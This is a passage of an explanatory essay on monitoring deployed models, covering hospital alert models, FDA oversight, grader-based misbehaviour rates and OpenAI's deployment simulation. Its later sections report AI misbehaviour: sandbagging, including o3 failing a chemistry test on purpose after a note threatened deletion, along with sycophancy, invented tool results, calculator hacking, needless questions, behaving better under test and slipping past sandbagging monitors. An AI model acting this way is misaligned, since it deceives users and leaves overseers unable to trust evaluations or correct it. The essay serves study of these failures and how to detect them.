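The model is the same in all three columns, but every measure gets worse as the hospital responds better to its warnings. In the last column the AUC is lower than it would be for guessing, because the only patients who still collapse are the ones the model missed. A manager who looked only at these measures might switch off a model that prevents 80 collapses in every 10,000 patients.

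A model that had deteriorated could produce some of the same figures. If it flagged only half of the 100 patients and treatment did nothing, its sensitivity would also be 50%. The raw counts are more informative. With a useful model and a treatment that prevents three quarters of the flagged collapses, 40 patients collapse, 20 of them without a warning. With the deteriorated model, 100 collapse, 50 of them without a warning. But the counts would also fall if the hospital admitted healthier patients, so lower counts are evidence that the model is useful, but not proof.

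Retraining the model on such records can make matters worse, because it may learn that the patients staff treated were never in danger. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients survived more often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have sent home some of the patients who most needed help.

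### Silent running, withheld alerts and patient outcomes

One way to avoid the problem is to run the model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, as hospitals around Boston did with Epic's sepsis model. Doctors still treat the patients they are worried about, so even this record isn't completely free of the effects of treatment.

The ethical problem with a silent run is that flagged patients get no extra help. If alerts would prevent three quarters of the collapses among them, a silent run of 10,000 patients includes 60 collapses that the hospital could have prevented. Withholding alerts is easier to defend while nobody knows whether they work, since they could also lead to needless treatment. Once the alerts are known to work, another silent run is much harder to defend, but one from before the launch can't show how well the model performs two years later.

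A hospital could instead switch the alerts on and withhold a small share at random. If it withholds 5%, 28 of the 560 alerts per 10,000 patients never appear. About four of those 28 patients will collapse, and an alert would have prevented three of those collapses. Four collapses are too few for a useful estimate of the positive predictive value. To measure it to within four percentage points, the hospital would have to withhold about 300 alerts, which would require roughly 110,000 patients and lead to about 33 preventable collapses.

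Finding out whether the alerts help takes fewer patients, and for most hospitals it is also the more important question. With about 110 flagged patients whose alerts appear and 110 whose alerts don't, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Withholding the alerts would lead to about a dozen preventable collapses. An ethics committee might refuse the study, or might allow it only for patients with scores just above the threshold, where the benefit of treatment is least certain. The hospital would then learn little about the patients with the highest scores.

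Another option is to adjust the figures statistically, using flagged patients whom staff did not treat. But staff tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so the untreated ones do not represent the others well. Banks have a similar problem when they estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

Instead of measuring the model's accuracy, the hospital can compare what happens to patients with and without alerts, for example by introducing the alerts ward by ward in a random order. In the example with the three-quarters effect, wards with alerts would have 40 collapses per 10,000 patients and wards still waiting would have 100. Patients on the later wards go without alerts for a time, but a hospital that can't train all its staff at once has to make some wards wait anyway. The weakness of this method is that it doesn't show why a result is disappointing. The model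 may be poor, staff may ignore it, or the treatment may not work.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

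### What hospitals monitor

Hospitals do some of this checking themselves. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would soon be readmitted. Its AUC was above the usual standard, but an oversight committee asked how often its flags were correct and learned that most were wrong. The institute warns that staff who get ten alerts a week, with only one or two correct, soon learn to ignore them. That concern is sensible, although if care teams were already acting on the flags, some of the apparent errors may have been readmissions they prevented.

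The institute recommends monitoring whether patients benefit and whether clinicians use the tool, as well as the model's statistics. Some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. The institute acknowledges that most hospitals are far from doing this. They rely on manual audits and occasional reviews, and they can't buy ready-made software that tracks a model continuously and breaks down the results by patient group.

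Sharing results between hospitals could help. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* describes how the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, plans for hospitals to publish agreed measures of how each model performs locally. ECRI, a non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, has opened its reporting network to AI incidents. According to HIT Consultant, its engineers and clinical specialists investigate each report and follow up with the hospital that sent it. Babic and colleagues want such independent investigations for serious cases, because the FDA mostly has to accept reports as written.

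Somebody also has to be able to act on the results. At a conference in November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide who may take a device offline before they start using the device. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray AI has interpreted, but if the doctor only glances at it, nobody knows how many serious errors get through.

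### The FDA's request and what followed

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment*, which set no policy, acknowledges that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asks which measures hospitals and companies use, what should trigger a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. The law firm Covington points out that most of the agency's earlier guidance on real-world evidence dealt with one-time studies, so continuous monitoring was a new direction.

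In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 members, wanted the strictest monitoring for the riskiest devices, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It also wanted event reports to cover unstable algorithms and differences between a model's training data and a hospital's patients, which would address part of the problem that Babic and colleagues describe. But it warned against heavy new duties because small and rural hospitals may lack the staff for them. Yet monitoring may matter most at these hospitals, since their patients may differ most from the data companies use to build their models. *Stakeholders Tell FDA Real-World Data Essential In Evaluating AI-Device Performance* (Bossetta, 2025) reports that respondents more generally told the agency real-world data were essential.

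Babic and colleagues had already proposed that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly performance update that also reports any important changes in the training data or the conditions of use. The update would include results for different groups of patients and checks that similar patients get similar answers, which an accuracy figure alone does not provide.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which it describes as a step towards a regulatory approach (FDA 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the agency is considering accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and regular reviews by clinicians of a sample of outputs. Lenz notes that the agency may need new legal powers for this and has been reluctant to make such trades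 in the past. The trade would be risky if the monitoring were weak, and Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's key units left in early 2025. The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*).

The most concrete step so far is a contract for ECRI to monitor AI devices in hospitals, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. According to a Taiwanese news report, 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, hospitals that join will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will show the results. Together these could provide the denominators that MAUDE lacks. But if the website compares hospitals or devices by positive predictive value alone, a hospital that responds well to its alerts could show 4%, compared with 14% at a hospital that ignores the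 same alerts. To avoid that, ECRI would also need to collect data on who received treatment and what happened to them.

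## What do measured misbehaviour rates tell the developers of language models?

A deployed language model has no single accuracy, because many requests have no agreed right answer. People can mark a sum right or wrong, but not a condolence letter or advice about a family quarrel. Even where a right answer exists, the developer often doesn't know it. Rao and colleagues, in their report on monitoring deployed AI, list missing "ground truth" as an obstacle and cite research describing ground-truth labels as delayed, costly or entirely unavailable.

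Developers therefore measure a narrower quantity, the misbehaviour rate, which is the share of a model's answers that show one specified fault, such as helping with a violent crime or falsely claiming to have searched the web. Every answer must be judged, and at two minutes each, a person would need about 17 years of full-time work to judge a million, so developers usually use another language model, called a grader.

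### False flags from the grader

Suppose one answer in 10,000 shows a certain fault, a true rate of 0.01%. The grader catches 90% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which sounds very good. In a million answers it produces these flags:

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 90 |
| Not faulty | 999,900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,090 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are real. The measured rate is 0.109%, eleven times the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, so the measured rate barely reflects changes in the model.

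*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured rate in the same way as the hospital worked out its new base rate during the outbreak. Rearranged, that formula is

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, this gives the correct rate, 0.01%. But a developer has to estimate both figures from answers that people have already judged, and for a rare fault the estimate of specificity has to be extremely precise. With 10,000 harmless answers, the developer should expect about ten false flags but could plausibly get five or fifteen. Five would give a corrected rate of 0.066%, more than six times too high, and fifteen would give a rate below zero.

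Having people read a sample of the flags takes less work. In a sample of 300, they would find about 25 real faults, which would put the share of flags that are correct between roughly 5% and 11%. Multiplying that share by the fraction of answers flagged removes the false flags from the estimate. The estimate still omits the ten faulty answers that the grader missed among almost a million others.

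OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* acknowledges the same difficulty with conversations that suggest psychosis or suicidal thinking. These are so rare that small differences in how the company measures them can greatly change the numbers it reports.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Error rates on deliberately difficult questions, like those in one of the Astra card's test sets, don't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In 2026 a group at OpenAI published a way to forecast this, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call deployment simulation:

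1. **Sample.** They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. **Replay.** The new model writes the next answer.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. **Forecast.** Graders count each known fault in the new answers, and the resulting rate is the forecast for real use.
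5. **Check.** After the release, the same graders count the same faults in real conversations with the new model.

Because the sample is random, common requests appear as often as they do in real use, and nobody has to guess what people will ask. The replayed conversations also look much less like tests to a model than ordinary evaluations do.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Eleven categories cover harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine cover mostly dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing the results of a web search. They left out business customers, programmers' direct use of the models and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates cover only part of the models' use.

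The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their forecasts before its release, improved the method afterwards, and registered new forecasts a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then corrected two mistakes in their comparison figures, both of which had made their method look better than it was. The table shows six of the 20 results, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
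|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### Better at direction than at size

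The first row shows the method's best result. The rate of misstated or invented tool results more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A developer with that forecast could have worked on the fault before release.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a large change would be a rise or a fall. Across three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that earlier models had failed on. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed in that test, so it couldn't predict a direction.

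The direction of a change is easier to predict because the researchers replay conversations with both the old and the new model, and some of the errors cancel. For hateful content, both simulated rates were too low, but they correctly showed an increase. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 and the real one from 17.9 to 39.0.

Forecasts of the rates themselves did less well. Williams and colleagues had predicted that they would beat the simplest possible forecast, which is that every rate stays where it was with the previous model. They scored each forecast by a penalty that is lowest when the forecast equals the real rate:

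penalty = −[real rate × ln(forecast) + (1 − real rate) × ln(1 − forecast)]

The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so there was no overall gain (p = 0.66). Three behaviours almost entirely determined this result. In units of one hundred-thousandth, the simulation's penalty was 97 lower for invented tool results, but 100 higher for statements the model's own reasoning treated as false and 57 higher for calculator hacking. For the other 17 behaviours combined, it was about 5 higher. A test that depends so heavily on three behaviours leaves the method unproven, but can't show that it is useless.

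The penalty also gives more weight to common behaviours, regardless of how much harm they do. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3, and the real rate was 4.6. This error was proportionally worse than the one for false statements, but it added only about a fortieth as much to the penalty. Accuracy has the same weakness when some errors do more harm than others.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is expected, since assuming no change works well when little changes. However, a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot.

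Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across 60 comparisons, on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of no change would presumably correlate strongly too, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, whichever model people use.

### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer with GPT-5.4, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the previous rate. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought OpenAI had nearly solved the problem.

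To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself, and most of the largest errors did. With a perfect copy of the real conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the software they used to generate the answers differed from ChatGPT's own, and they have since fixed this. This is plausible for a behaviour that depends on a browser, but only new forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

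Tool use remains difficult to replay, because an unreleased model can't be allowed to send real emails or change real files. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, another language model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

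The forecasts have another limitation that better software would not fix. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the "real" rates, so the two could agree perfectly even if most of the flags were false. If graders flag 3.7 answers per 100,000 for self-harm, all 3.7 could be false, but even then this grader would be far more specific than the one in the example above. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports. For dishonest behaviour, however, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may not reveal their intentions there.

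Researchers audited GPT-5.4's real conversations for unknown misbehaviour and found nothing new. Run on older data, the same audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out new behaviours that occur in more than about 3 answers in 100,000, provided that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times. They tested that assumption on only one behaviour, which was fairly common. A simulation of this size would probably miss a much rarer catastrophe.

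### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A grader can count only the faults that somebody has specified. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and quickly withdrew it because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

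OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model generally did well on the company's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reactions.

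An A/B test based on approval was the wrong way to detect this fault, because people often like flattery and a more flattering model may therefore score better. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also used to train the model, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Similar feedback therefore probably helped cause the fault and then helped get the faulty model approved.

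OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users' written complaints were probably more informative than their ratings, since in a complaint users can describe a fault that nobody thought to measure.

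OpenAI now says it will block a launch over concerns like the testers', even when the numbers look good. That seems right for a product that many people ask for personal advice. But the testers' doubts look more convincing in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. A company that always acted on such doubts would delay some good updates.

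OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The 20 categories in the 2026 simulation still don't include flattery itself. The closest categories are encouraging emotional dependence, which the forecast underestimated by a factor of three, and reinforcing delusional beliefs.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's models got worse that summer without the company changing the models themselves. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the trouble to three faults in the software that runs Claude:

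- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went astray.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
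- A change made in the same days exposed a hidden bug that could discard the most likely next word. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company says this is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed. Averaging must also have hidden some of the decline, since a 20-point drop in accuracy on 0.8% of requests lowers the overall average by only 0.16 points.

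An average over requests also understates how many people had a problem. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so for some users the share of misrouted messages was much higher than the average.

User reports revealed the problem, but the early ones looked like the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day. The company fixed the first fault on 4 September, a month after it began, but the fix took two more weeks to reach every platform. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its service status page, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it find and isolate the bugs.

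Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where misdirected requests can occur. One software developer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) thought the company was relying too much on evaluations and noted that it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which each check one small piece of a program. For the second fault, at least, a simple check for unexpected characters is surely better than a benchmark, and Anthropic has added such a check.

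Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from March and April 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Another change contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a long pause in a session. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of software test. Anthropic again credits users' reports with allowing it to find and fix the problems.

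These cases may be typical. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents and found that 53% were "silent", meaning that the monitoring in place showed nothing wrong. That percentage is weak evidence, because the sample is small, includes at least one system that most people wouldn't call AI (the British Post Office's accounting software), and can't include failures that nobody ever noticed. Bajaj also cites a more telling case from another study, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

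### Obstacles to better monitoring

The NIST report helps explain why developers find such failures hard to catch. Rao and colleagues gathered anonymous statements at workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report is therefore good evidence of which obstacles practitioners complain about, but not of how common each one is.

Participants wanted performance baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review when a system departs from them. OpenAI's data suggest that good thresholds will be hard to set. For the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but a threshold tight enough to detect a typical change of model would also raise alarms in ordinary weeks.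 A reported rate also depends on which weeks it includes.

Logs are often spread across many systems. Claude ran on three kinds of hardware, and customers could also reach it through Amazon and Google. The share of requests that were misdirected peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own service but never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so someone with only Google's records would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

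Privacy protections limit monitoring. Anthropic's engineers took longer to find the bugs because they couldn't freely read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Most users would presumably want to keep that protection. Asking users for their opinions has drawbacks too. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Approval can also mislead, as the GPT-4o ratings show.

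Finally, companies have little reason to disclose what they find. Participants mentioned a "lack of incentives to report incidents" and how much relevant information companies treat as proprietary. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for their detailed accounts, but in both cases users had already noticed that something was wrong. If a model more often states as true what it treated as false in its reasoning, users may not notice, and the developer then faces no pressure from them to explain.

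Outsiders can check some of this. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. That is better than guessing, but WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may work less well for other companies' models or for agents that use many tools.

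## Can a score show that a model is holding back or behaving differently under test?

From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, and Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) put the number of cars at about 482,000.

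Volkswagen's cars did meet the emissions standard in the laboratory, and more tests there would only have produced more passes. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes how researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed the cars' emissions in ordinary driving in 2014. The results raised questions that led the EPA and California's air regulator to uncover the software.

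A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is scoring below its ability on purpose, which is called strategic underperformance or sandbagging. A model that scores well on a test of conduct may behave well in general or only in tests. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour.

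For a low score, the problem is easy to write down:

odds of unwilling against unable, after the test = odds before the test × P(low score if unwilling) ÷ P(low score if unable)

If an unwilling model is as likely to get a given score as an unable one, that score doesn't change the odds that the model is holding back. OpenAI similarly says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it is difficult to tell conclusively from a model's actions alone whether it performed poorly on purpose.

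For a good safety score, suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Then

measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × real rate

If a model misbehaves in 1% of real use, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.01%. In 1,000 tests there is a 90% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and the rule of three would then put the upper limit at 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. A million tests could be more misleading, because they would give a precise estimate that is 100 times too low.

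### How well models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured this at OpenAI alongside their deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages from real past conversations. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the written reasoning that accompanied GPT-5.2's answers for signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

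| Where the transcripts came from | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for covert misconduct | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% |

The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Williams and colleagues say its false alarms in real traffic mostly came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It classed real and simulated conversations as tests about equally often, so replaying a conversation seems to add hardly any sign of a test.

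That result may not carry over to agents that use tools. When OpenAI simulated Astra working on coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions used several different models, so part of the gap may come from Astra itself rather than the simulation.

The last two columns of the table also differ greatly. GPT-5.2 identified practically every test for cheating when asked, but its reasoning during those tests mentioned a test only 1.2% of the time. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports a similar gap for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. These figures don't show how often a model noticed a test and didn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying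 Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while it was answering.

Recognising a test also doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) therefore measures only whether models can recognise tests, not whether they tend to act on that recognition, which researchers are only beginning to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness across 37 open models and found that most of them did not rise and fall together. The one strong link was that models better at recognising tests were less affected by how somebody framed a harmful request (a correlation of −0.79). A high recognition rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves differently under test.

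### Models that somebody told or trained to do it

Models can hold back when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that compared models' ordinary accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with their accuracy when instructed to aim for a particular level. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions held back more readily, which is unsurprising because they had been instructed to do so. The result matters if a developer or user wants a low score, but it is not evidence that a model would hold back unasked.

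The effect also depends on the task. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on programming tasks and then produced correct code. One explanation in the paper is that code has to be valid and has to run. That seems incomplete, since a program can run and still give the wrong answer.

A model's reasoning will not always show whether it is holding back, either. OpenAI told Astra to underperform and found that monitors designed to detect sandbagging could miss it.

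Other researchers train a model to behave differently under test, so that they can check a detection method against a known answer. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints more often when it is being tested than in real use. Type hints are optional notes in a Python program about the kind of data it handles, so the habit is harmless. They first trained the model on documents describing the habit, then on its own answers that showed it.

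Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used similar models to check whether looking for mentions of a test is enough. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention remained. The main model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points. So a model can behave differently under test even when its reasoning contains no detectable mention of one. Because the habit was planted in these models, the results don't show how often such a habit would arise by itself.

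### Ordinary released models

The best-known case of unprompted underperformance involves o3, an OpenAI model. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave o3 chemistry questions along with a concealed note warning that any model with a high score would be deleted. According to O'Brien, o3 worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This shows that a released model can hold back without being told to. But it is a single case from an artificial scenario in which the note supplied the motive, and it doesn't show how often models hold back in ordinary tests.

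To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter the recognition while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic damped internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Its good conduct may therefore have depended partly on recognising tests, though damping those features might also have made it easier to lead astray for other reasons.

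A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences, and its experiments on open models found effects that differed in direction as well as size. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, the model took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 simulated security tasks. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and the institute couldn't say how much this influenced its behavior. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the test makes it look more dangerous than it is.

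Comparisons between different prompts are weaker evidence. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that six models refused test prompts 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than prompts that resembled real use, but the test prompts may have asked for worse things. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK institute, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Such mentions roughly doubled between two versions of one model that differed only in about three extra weeks of training.

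OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100, an apparent 200-fold improvement. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

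A more encouraging check in the same system card suggests that Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't depend on its stated awareness of being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed any awareness of a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. Awareness that Astra didn't put into words could still have played a part.

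### Scores worse than guessing

A score alone can point to deliberate underperformance in one situation, when it is well below what guessing would produce. When neuropsychologists suspect that a patient is faking memory loss, for instance to win compensation, they give the patient a multiple-choice test. Someone who remembers nothing will guess and get a predictable share right. A patient who does much worse than that must have known some of the answers in order to avoid them.

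On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3

On a 100-question test with four options per question, someone who guessed every answer would get 25 right on average. A score of 12 is three standard deviations below that, and a guesser would score 12 or less about once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who knew 52 of the answers, deliberately chose wrong answers to those questions and guessed the other 48 would get about 12 right.

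A very low score is strong evidence that someone is holding back, but a higher score doesn't rule it out. If the same person knew only 20 answers and avoided those, the expected score would be 20, well within the range of honest guessing. Someone who gives wrong answers to half the questions they know may score far above chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

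Cacioli tried the method on three small language models, using 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. Cacioli told the models that they were taking a test and should deliberately underperform. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject came out below chance, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%.

When Cacioli told the models to "deliberately underperform", two of them, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions in each subject. They were able to avoid right answers, since their accuracy fell as low as 2.4% when they were told to pick the least likely option.

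The third model, Llama-3-8B, did score lower, but by favouring certain positions in the list. It chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. A model that does this can be right by accident, so its accuracy falls towards chance rather than below it. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 points when it was supposed to be underperforming.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new letter, to rule out the possibility that the wrong answers at E and F happened to be tempting. Llama chose E for 51% of the questions before the rotation and 50% after it. With the rotated options, Llama was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall when it was answering honestly.

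Llama's preference for certain positions was strong but not absolute. It was right on 72% of the questions with their answer at E, whereas a model that ignored the questions and chose E half the time would be right on about 50%. After the rotation, Llama repeated the same letter on only 37% of questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation, so the main planned test was inconclusive. But how often Llama chose each letter overall hardly changed, which is enough to explain why the below-chance test failed.

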